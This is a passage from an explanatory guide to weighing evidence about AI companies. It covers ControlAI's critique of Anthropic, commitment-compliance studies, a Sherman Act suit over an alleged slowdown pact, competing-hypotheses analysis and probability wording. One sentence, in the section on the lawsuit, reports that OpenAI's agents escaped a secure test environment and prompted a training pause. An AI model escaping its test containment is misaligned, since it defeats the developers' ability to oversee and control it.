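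ControlAI's main evidence was a CNN interview with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Anderson Cooper asked him whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. ControlAI reports that his answer "opened bluntly" with "We're going to keep building it." In the full answer, Clark then compared AI development to a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal". He said the world might one day want a brake, so it could focus on using the science AI had already produced instead of just accelerating. ControlAI quoted the opening accurately but left out the part that answered Cooper's question.

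ControlAI also says that Clark, in his answer about the dangers, "sidestepped" the possibility of losing control and talked about trusting AI systems as if they were new colleagues. He did talk about trust, but finished by asking how people could "maintain control" over huge numbers of AI scientists that work much faster than humans. Readers who saw only ControlAI's extracts would think his interview contradicted the post, when the two were fairly consistent.

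The claim that Anthropic made no concrete commitments is also slightly wrong. In the post, Anthropic promised to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies within months, and to publish the results. This promise demands little of the company, far less than a promise to slow down would, but outsiders can check whether the company kept it.

Some of ControlAI's other evidence would look the same if Anthropic were sincere. ControlAI argues that Anthropic probably copied its technique from OpenAI, because all of Anthropic's founders used to work there. People who left OpenAI because they disapproved of its methods would have the same employment history. ControlAI also quotes a statement from two years earlier in which Amodei called a pause the "most extreme" version of an extreme position. This could show that Anthropic tells different audiences different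 things, or that it became more worried as AI improved.

Vague wording is only weak evidence (a likelihood ratio not far above 1) that a company wanted to please everyone, because a company that was unsure when a pause would help and whether competitors would join in would also write vaguely. A specific proposal would have been more informative, such as a law that said what would trigger a pause and that would apply to Anthropic's own next model.

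The headlines' claim that Anthropic had called for a slowdown was false in June but much closer to the truth by the end of the year. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that sets out principles for AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Johnson reports that Anthropic also urged federal pauses in AI training when it announced its six-week delay. ControlAI had predicted that the companies' talking points would adapt but that "little will change in terms of actions". The November delay is weak evidence against that prediction, and whether Anthropic lobbies for a binding law will be a better test.

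### How often do companies keep their commitments?

The best systematic evidence concerns promises to the White House. In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and help people identify AI-generated content.

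*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against detailed criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 54% in the published paper and 52% in another version. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. An earlier check by the news site Transformer, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also found shortcomings.

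The scores measure visible compliance, so an average of 54% doesn't mean that the companies broke almost half their promises. A company that protects its models well but says nothing about it gets the same mark as one that does nothing. This matters most for security, where companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves. The commitments were also vague, and other researchers might have turned them into stricter or looser criteria. The scores are better for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them meant what it said, and even a comparison favours companies that publish a lot.

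The study's main advantage is that its list of promises was fixed before the results were examined. Every company was judged on the same eight commitments, and kept commitments counted as much as broken ones.

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects "inconsistent statements, shifting baseline tactics, and promises broken" by AI companies, and compares what each company says with what it does. Such a list is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it can't show how reliable a company is. Suppose one developer makes 10 promises and breaks 5, while another makes 100 and breaks 10. A list of broken promises makes the second developer look twice as bad, even though it kept 90% of its promises and the first kept only half.

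Many of ControlAI's entries aren't broken promises. One contrasts Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within three years with Anthropic's lobbying over California's SB 1047. That may be hypocritical, but it doesn't break a promise, because the warning was a forecast. The entry also omits Anthropic's later, cautiously favourable assessment of the bill. Another entry contrasts Sam Altman's fear of "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder worries, but he may simply have changed his mind.

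The entry closest to a broken promise alleges that Anthropic said it would not work to advance the most powerful AI, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as better than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz believed at the time that Anthropic had made such a promise, but he concedes that it may never have strictly done so. He complains that the company knew people had this impression and were making career decisions based on it. If so, the episode resembles the later dispute over Anthropic's safety policy, and two such episodes are a good reason to ask the company for exact wording next time.

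Companies select evidence that favors them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one of its public safety goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. A fair record should include this as a kept promise, but Anthropic chose the goal, set the deadline and judged the result. Karnofsky says that the company picked goals it thought it could achieve, so a high success rate on them is weaker evidence of good faith than one promise it kept even though doing so hurt the company.

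To build a fairer record, an analyst could collect every promise a company made in a given period before checking what became of any. Each entry would need the exact wording, the date, the exceptions and a rough estimate of how hard the promise would be to keep. Some promises couldn't be classed as kept or broken because they aren't due yet, outsiders can't check them, or the company withdrew them first. Anthropic's promise to pause belongs among the withdrawn ones. A company could deserve very little trust without having broken any promises if it withdrew only the ones that were hard to keep, always shortly before they fell due.

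## Testing the conclusion against objections, and how this misleads

An analyst who has weighed the evidence and discounted the company's promises will have reached a conclusion, and will probably have grown fond of it. Before stating it, they should try to find out whether it is wrong:

1. Write down the conclusion and how probable it seems.
2. List the objections that would lower that probability most if they were right, preferably in the words of people who make them.
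3. For each objection, write down what one would expect to see if it were right, and what if it were wrong.
4. Look for it.
5. Record the new probability, even if it hasn't moved.

Some objections deserve much more time than others. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure of an accusation. One objection has a 20% chance of being right, and would then bring the probability down to 10%. If the analyst checks it and finds it wrong, the probability rises to 85%. Another objection is as likely to be right as wrong, but would only move the probability to 68% or 72%. In both cases the possible results average out at the original 70%:

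0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 85% = 70%

0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 72% = 70%

An analyst's expected confidence after a check, averaged over the possible results according to how likely each is, should equal their current confidence. If they expected the check to lower their confidence on average, they should have lowered it already. But a check can overturn an accusation only if some possible result would make the accusation improbable, for example by bringing its probability down to 10%.

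It also helps to know whether an objection denies the evidence, explains it differently, or limits the conclusion. Suppose a woman accuses her neighbour of cutting down her apple tree to improve his view, and mentions the sawdust on his boots. He can deny the evidence by showing that his boots are clean. He can explain it differently by saying that a storm blew the tree over and he sawed up the trunk to clear the path. Or he can limit the conclusion by admitting that he cut the tree down but saying he thought it was on his land.

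If a reply is a denial, the analyst has to recheck the source. If it offers a different explanation, the analyst has to add that to the list of rival explanations and give it a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence. If it only limits the accusation, the analyst has to include the limit in the conclusion, but the rest of the accusation stands. People who like the accused often treat a limit as a refutation, even though the harm still happened.

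### Did four AI companies agree to slow down?

The lawsuit that four chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September 2026 is a good practice case because nearly all the evidence is public. The subscribers are suing under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the companies are accused of "publicly agreeing" to slow down together.

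Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress so that safety work could keep up. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with his proposals. In the lawsuit, subscribers argue that an agreement among the main competitors that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" makes their paid subscriptions less valuable.

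They also trace the coordination to July. Huamani reports that senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that month in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research.

The subscribers carefully limited their objection to agreements between competitors. They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their case therefore depends on whether there was an agreement. Four people can agree *that* AI should develop more slowly without making a deal *to* develop it more slowly, and everything known about 12 September shows only the shared opinion.

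#### What the law looks for besides matching behaviour

Competitors often do the same thing for the same reason. Two cafés on the same street might both close early because of a snowstorm, without any agreement. But if both close on the busiest Saturday of the summer, and neither has a staff shortage or a broken oven, they may well have talked. American courts therefore don't infer an agreement from parallel behaviour alone. They look for additional facts, called plus factors, such as private contacts shortly before the companies acted, or acts that would have hurt each company unless the others did the same.

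The leading case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), resembles this one. Telephone and internet subscribers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that moving into a neighbour's territory might make quick money but that didn't make it right. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company, as a former local monopoly, had ordinary reasons to stay in its own territory. It also noted that the subscribers had quoted only part of the executive's statement.

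The AI subscribers have a better precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them at the top and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The distributors largely did as he asked. Nobody produced evidence that they had spoken to each other, but the Supreme Court still found an agreement, because each knew the others had received the same request and that the plan would only work if they all took part.

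The subscribers' strongest argument compares Amodei's essay to the cinema manager's letter and the three replies to the distributors' acceptances. Its weakness is that the coverage of the AI lawsuit mentions no date, limit or release that the companies agreed on, whereas the cinema manager named his terms and the distributors then changed their contracts. The July statement shows that slowing down alone hurts a company, but this does little for the subscribers unless the companies did slow down together.

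Good intentions would be a weak legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from unsafe buildings. The objection that the leaders only wanted AI to be safe therefore limits what one can conclude about their characters, but does not rebut the accusation that they made a deal.

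#### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

Amodei wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated "or at least enabled" discussions between AI companies. He said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) says Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need a waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. This summary makes it sound as if Amodei warned that a plan was illegal and Altman went ahead with it anyway. The longer quotations are milder. Amodei wanted the waiver for conversations about safety, and Altman wanted to begin work that was apparently meant to give people confidence in OpenAI's safety, most of which a company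 can do alone.

Amodei's request for a waiver is moderate evidence against an existing secret agreement, because someone who had already made an illegal deal would be unwise to draw the government's attention to it. The request doesn't rule out a deal, since he might have wanted legal cover for talks that had already started. It also shows that he knew such talks were legally risky, which could be used against him if the companies held them anyway.

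Altman's reply is weaker evidence. If the companies had an agreement, he could have meant that they should start carrying it out. If they didn't, he could have meant that OpenAI would improve its own safety work in the meantime. The reply is about equally likely in either case, although a lawyer who knew of a secret deal would surely have advised him not to post it.

#### The objections and what became of them

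| Objection to "they agreed to slow down" | What it does | What to look for | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replies endorsed only part of Amodei's essay | Denies the evidence | The full text of each reply | Altman welcomed federal safety requirements, and the quoted passages contain no promise to slow down |
| Each leader already held this opinion | Explains it otherwise | Similar statements from before September, and no shared drafts or calls | Several AI leaders had long talked about common safety standards; nothing is known about drafts or calls |
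| They agreed only to ask for regulation | Limits the conclusion | Joint lobbying without any commitment about their own models | The July statement and Amodei's essay both appealed to the government |
| They agreed, but nobody slowed down | Limits the conclusion | Release dates and interrupted training | OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic delayed a model in November, each citing its own safety problems |

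The reason for OpenAI's pause weakens it as evidence for the subscribers. According to a Fortune headline from 26 September, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again, and it was pausing training for the second time. A company with escaping agents might pause regardless of what its competitors were doing. Anthropic likewise said it held back its model to strengthen safeguards against hacking.

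An analyst who began at 40% might lower that to 30% after reading Altman's reply in full, and to 20% after finding that some of the leaders had said similar things for years. The two limits would change the wording of the conclusion rather than its probability, because a deal to lobby together would still be a deal, though one that the subscribers say they don't mind. These numbers are only illustrations, but writing them down shows a reader how much each objection lowered the estimate.

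The opposite conclusion, that no agreement existed, also needs to be tested against objections. The best objection is that the four leaders could have talked before 12 September. If they did, one would expect shared drafts, calls between their offices, or replies that were ready before the essay appeared. Outsiders can't check for any of these, so they can't rule the objection out. The public evidence gives little reason to believe in an agreement, but it can't show that there was none.

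No ruling in *Buist v. Anthropic* had been reported by early December 2026. The companies will presumably rely on *Twombly* and ask the judge to dismiss the case before they have to hand over any messages.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a formal method for this kind of test. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it, a habit that psychologists call confirmation bias. The US and British governments both recommend it in handbooks for analysts. It has eight steps:

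1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column, ignoring the positive ones. The explanation with the least against it is the most likely.
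6. Check whether the result depends on a few ratings that might be wrong.
7. Report the conclusion, including how the other explanations did.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

For the alleged slowdown agreement, a small matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | They agreed to slow down | Each wants a slower pace | They said it for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders backed the idea on the same day | +1 | +1 | +1 |
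| Amodei publicly asked for a waiver | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Altman said OpenAI need not wait | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed a model | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **0** | **−1** |

The request for a waiver is fairly consistent with the leaders putting on a show. President Trump had rejected their calls for regulation, so someone who wanted credit for a slowdown that would never happen could ask for permission and expect not to get it.

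Step 4 is useful because it removes the same-day statements and Altman's reply, the evidence newspapers quoted most. By step 5, the best explanation is that each leader independently wants a slower pace. But step 6 shows that this result is fragile. If the analyst decides that a guilty executive might well ask for legal cover, and changes the −1 for the waiver to 0, the agreement explanation ties for first place.

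The scoring rule is the worst part of ACH. Suppose one explanation has three small problems, each rated −1, and another has a single devastating one, rated −2. ACH ranks the second explanation higher, because −2 is better than −3. But if each small problem has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and the devastating one has a ratio of 0.01, the first explanation keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of its weight, while the second keeps a hundredth. The evidence therefore favors the first explanation by a factor of about 50. The scoring rule also leaves out priors and gives no credit for evidence that strongly supports an explanation.

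### Does ACH work?

Researchers have tested ACH much less than its popularity would suggest, and most of the results are disappointing.

The most favourable result comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The researchers asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked in intelligence, to investigate the 1989 explosion that destroyed a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and judged three possible causes. Half of them learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read.

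The researchers measured how strongly people's existing opinions correlated with their ratings of the next batch. A correlation of 0 would have meant no bias of this kind. Among people with no intelligence experience, it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Each of these subgroups had only five to seven people. Across all 24 participants, those who used ACH were not significantly more willing than the others to give up the explanation they first favoured. Nobody knows what caused the explosion, so the study can't show whether ACH brought anyone closer to the truth.

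A later experiment used a problem with a right answer. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how many of its members had each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language. If the traits were treated as independent, Bayes' rule gave the most likely tribe a probability of 46%. Half the analysts had just been trained in ACH and used it, and the other half worked as they liked.

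Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 others whose answers could be scored. Only three analysts in the ACH group took account of how common each tribe was, compared with 13 in the other group. One would expect this, since the ACH matrix has no row for priors. Dhami and colleagues also found that five of the 25 followed ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Most of the others used the evidence on both sides, which was more sensible than the rule they had learned.

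The same analysts also gave each tribe a probability. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) summarises the results, which Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami published in 2018. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% for those who used ACH and 154% for the others. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. With so few analysts, either gap could be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which traits were informative, but they didn't turn this into better answers.

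Two simple corrections worked better than the method. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging just three people's answers gave most of that improvement. Part of the improvement is a mathematical effect that also appears when averaging random numbers, but averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers didn't. Someone judging a claim about an AI company can ask two colleagues for their own estimates before the three of them discuss it, then average all three.

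Other experiments used different tasks and found no more benefit. Karvetski and Mandel cite one by Martha Whitesmith (2019), in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. She based her scenario on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, and tested the version of ACH that the British government taught its analysts. The possibility that someone was lying had the most effect on how far her participants believed a report.

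The layout of the matrix may even encourage the bias Heuer wanted to remove. In a 2024 experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university compared two explanations. Those who saw the explanations as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but the usual ACH layout, with explanations as columns, did no better than plain text. In a second study, of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each explanation without prompting, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Perhaps ACH helps professionals so little because fewer of them rely only on supporting evidence in the first place.

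#### What defenders of ACH reply

Defenders say puzzles about tribes are too artificial, because real analysts don't get exact percentages and their sources may be lying. Karvetski and Mandel designed an experiment to meet this objection. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a police background check and two informants of differing reliability. The evidence was worded in phrases such as "likely" and "possibly true", and each participant first said what probability these phrases suggested to them. The ACH group showed no advantage on any test of coherence. Its members also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as support for whichever one it mentioned.

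Defenders also say that ACH is meant to rank explanations, so asking for exact probabilities is unfair. But the British analysts who used it ranked the tribes about as badly as those who didn't. Defenders often then argue that ACH can't do any harm and that agencies have to do something. But it takes up training time, and Karvetski and Mandel report that people using ACH in another experiment treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An analyst who made this mistake with the slowdown lawsuit would count the three replies to Amodei's essay as three separate signs of a deal, although all three responded to the same essay.

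A better defence is that a matrix lets colleagues see exactly where they disagree. None of these experiments tested that, because everyone worked alone and for hours at most. David Mandel co-wrote several of the most critical papers, so they are less independent of each other than they appear. Other researchers did the studies of the Iowa explosion and of Iraqi weapons, but their results were hardly more encouraging.

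For claims about AI companies, it seems reasonable to keep the matrix as a checklist, since it forces the analyst to compare every item with every explanation. It also seems reasonable to drop the scoring, because likelihood ratios do that job better.

### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagreed. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), she, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. They outperformed even the groups whose devil's advocate happened to believe what he was arguing, apparently because the others knew he was playing a role.

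In a related experiment that year, the same three researchers and a colleague found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original opinion, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side and could stop worrying about it. But Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups decided better with a devil's advocate than when they simply took an expert's advice. So a devil's advocate seems to be better than no critic, but less useful than someone who really disagrees.

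Real critics of most claims about AI companies are easy to find. Someone who thinks the slowdown agreement is imaginary could show their reasoning to a lawyer who represents consumers in antitrust cases, and someone who is sure it exists could show theirs to a lawyer who defends companies. A chatbot told to object is a devil's advocate too. It can supply arguments the analyst has missed, but unlike a real critic, it won't be bothered if the analyst dismisses them.

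### Answering the easy objections

People who list objections to their own view tend to choose ones they can already answer. A supporter of the subscribers might raise the objection that the companies are competitors and would never cooperate, then refute it by mentioning that their employees signed a joint statement in July. This doesn't address the most important objection, that people can share an opinion without making a deal. A defender of the companies might refute the idea that four billionaires met in a hotel to divide the market, but not address the more important argument that a public invitation and public acceptances can amount to a deal. Both would then feel that their view had survived criticism.

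A list on which every objection fails is a warning sign. If an analyst gives five independent objections a 30% chance each of being right, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. One such list can occur by chance, but an analyst who keeps producing them is choosing objections badly. A simple remedy is to let an opponent choose the objections and to agree beforehand on what would count as an answer.

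### When missing evidence counts

Suppose the subscribers' lawyers read thousands of the companies' messages and find nothing about a pact. A supporter might say this proves how carefully the executives hid it. If the lawyers had found a message about a pact, the same supporter would have called that proof too. The claim would then be unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it.

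This is wrong because nobody can gain confidence from both possible results of a search. The probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average out at the starting probability. Suppose someone gives the pact a probability of 30%, and there is a 10% chance that a search will turn up a message that raises it to 90%. If the search finds nothing, the probability has to fall to about 23%, because 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 23.3% = 30%.

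How far the probability should fall depends on how good the search was. Someone who looks round a car park and sees no bus can be sure that there isn't one, but can't be sure that nobody has dropped an earring there. Missing evidence counts against a claim when two things are true: the evidence would probably exist if the claim were true, and the people who looked would probably have found it. If nobody would find such evidence when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is

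1 − (the chance of finding it if the claim is true).

The pact again starts at a probability of 30%. If it is real, journalists reading public statements might have a 5% chance of finding a record of it. Finding nothing then has a ratio of 0.95, which lowers the probability only to 29%. Lawyers with access to all four companies' messages might have an 80% chance. If they found nothing, the ratio would be 0.2, and the probability would drop to about 8%. The lack of leaked messages so far is therefore a poor defence for the companies, but finding nothing in a thorough court-ordered search would be a good one.

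Guilty people sometimes hide evidence, so an analyst can't dismiss the possibility. But hiding evidence often leaves traces, and someone who alleges it should say what traces to expect, such as deleted messages or a sudden move to an app that erases them. When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed to keep internal chats it had a duty to preserve. He told the jurors they could infer from this that the lost chats would have hurt the company. He had evidence that the chats had existed and that Google had let them disappear, which supports that inference much better than the mere fact that nobody has found any.

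Defenders of the companies can make their view unfalsifiable just as easily. If they call every private meeting between competitors "safety work" and every simultaneous delay a coincidence, no evidence could convince them there was a deal. Both they and the subscribers' supporters should be able to say what evidence would count against their view.

### Surviving a weak test

Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Someone who believes in the slowdown pact could predict that the four leaders will keep speaking warmly about safety, that none of them will denounce the others' proposals, and that they will meet at summits. All of this will probably happen with or without a pact. If each successful prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, ten of them have a combined ratio of only about 1.6, even if they are independent. A single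 successful prediction with a ratio of 10 would be much stronger evidence, but people who are fond of a claim seldom make such predictions because they could easily fail.

A risky prediction for the pact would be that two of the companies will hold back finished models for the same weeks, without either having found a fault in its own model, and resume on the same day. A company that slowed down independently would have no reason to match its competitor's dates. Whenever the companies stop at different times to fix their own problems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that autumn, the pact becomes less likely.

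## Stating the judgement and revising it

Suppose an analyst has tested whether the four AI companies have a slowdown pact and puts the probability at 20%. They could truthfully write "There is no good evidence of a pact" or "Nobody can rule out a pact", but the first would lead most readers to think the companies are innocent, and the second would lead most to suspect them.

A fuller report has five parts. For the pact, it might look like this:

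- The exact claim: in September 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed with each other to develop AI more slowly than they otherwise would.
- Its probability: about 20%.
- How firm the evidence is: not very, because nobody outside the companies has seen their messages.
- The best rival explanation: each of the four already wanted a slower pace and said so.
- What would change the judgement: drafts or calls between the companies before 12 September, or a court-ordered search that finds none.

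American intelligence analysts have to report in much the same way. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires them to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, name developments that would increase or reduce their uncertainty.

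### Probability and confidence

One footballer has scored 80 of 100 penalties, and another has scored four of five. Going only by their records, each has an 80% chance of scoring the next one. If both then miss three in a row, the first player's record falls to 80 out of 103, or 78%, while the second's falls to 4 out of 8, or 50%. The first estimate deserved much more confidence because it was based on 100 penalties rather than five.

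In ordinary speech, people use "confident" to mean "likely". Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a lesson on reading intelligence estimates, gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl. To prevent this confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Since 2007, the directive has also required them to explain their confidence levels. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that stated confidence levels without explaining them.

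Judgements about AI developers' intentions usually deserve low confidence, even when the probability is close to 0 or 1, because a single internal document could overturn them. A range can show part of this uncertainty. In the example of the 2025 complaints about Claude, the probability of a deliberate cut in quality ranged from 1% to 20%, depending on the prior and on how easily a guilty company could have published real bugs as a cover. A report of that result should give the range and both assumptions, so that a reader who disagrees with one can see how the estimate would change.

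### What readers understand by "likely"

In 1951 American intelligence warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that wrote the warning, had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what they had meant, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

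An old CIA survey asked analysts and policy staff what odds they attached to such expressions. Analysts most often gave 75% for "probably", 70% for "likely", 20% for "unlikely" and 50% for "may". Respondents agreed fairly well on most of these, but they all worked with intelligence reports, so the public's answers would probably vary more. A journalist whose headline says that a company "may have" trained its model on private data often means only that nobody has disproved it, but a reader could take the odds to be even.

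ODNI tries to fix the meanings. Analysts have to choose from one of these two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
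| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

The scale doesn't perfectly match ordinary usage. The CIA's respondents most often understood "unlikely" as 20%, the bottom of the word's official range.

Publishing a scale also helps little if readers have to look it up. In an online experiment with 924 people, readers with no guide to the ICD 203 terms interpreted them as the directive intends 32% of the time. The figure rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up made no substantial difference. David Budescu and colleagues found a similar problem in 24 countries with the scale used in climate change reports (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, 2014). Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and adding numbers helped.

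A numerical probability can carry information that a verbal category loses, though people sometimes object that numbers give a false impression of precision. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that they became less accurate when rounded to the nearest verbal category, including the categories that intelligence analysts use. Those forecasts were on questions with clear answers and frequent feedback. Estimates of a company's motives are surely rougher, so "about 20%" seems reasonable for them but "21.7%" doesn't.

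### One probability, four decisions

How probable a claim needs to be depends on what someone will do about it. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the harm of acting if it is false, and M the harm of failing to act if it is true. Acting is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer knowingly trained its models on customers' private files after promising not to. Four people have to decide what to do about it. The harms are invented, and only their ratio matters:

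| Decision | F | M | Act above | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator opens an inquiry | 1 | 9 | 10% | Open it |
| An engineer declines a job there | 1 | 3 | 25% | Decline |
| A court finds the developer liable | 1 | 1 | 50% | Don't find it liable |
| A newspaper prints the accusation as fact | 19 | 1 | 95% | Don't print it |

An unnecessary inquiry wastes some staff time, while a missed violation may go on for years. American law reflects this. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. In most civil cases the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which treats a wrong verdict for either side as equally bad. (Judges in the xAI and Musk lawsuits applied lower tests, because they were deciding whether the claims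 could proceed.)

The engineer's threshold depends on her circumstances. If she has no other offer, declining might do her six units of harm instead of one, and her threshold rises to 6 / (6 + 3), or 67%. She should then take the job, though her opinion of the developer hasn't changed.

The newspaper has the highest threshold because readers will treat what it prints as established, and a false accusation is hard to undo. The legal standard is lower. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials, and later public figures, can win a libel case only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A careful editor who thinks the accusation is 30% likely to be true can still report that a named customer has complained, what evidence he has and what the company replied, because the editor may well be 99% certain of those facts.

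People often confuse a decision with the probability behind it. A regulator that opens an inquiry hasn't reached a finding yet, and if it needs only a 10% probability of wrongdoing to open one, news of the inquiry is weak evidence of guilt. A court that finds a company not liable may still think the accusation is 45% likely to be true.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats. Nobody yet knows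 what the new system does.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Hunt's *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here's why* (2026). *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, also covers his doubts.

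This dispute involves several claims, and some of them can be true at once. For example, Mestre could have found the repeats first, and Claude could have found them later without any help from Mestre's files but with more guidance from people than Anthropic suggested in its announcement.

#### Who saw it first, and how much people helped

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) collects both sides' statements. Mestre's team came across the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" describing the system. Both can be right, because his team hadn't published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said, "Many of us know about these systems." This gives Mestre some support, but it doesn't show that others knew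 about the repeats.

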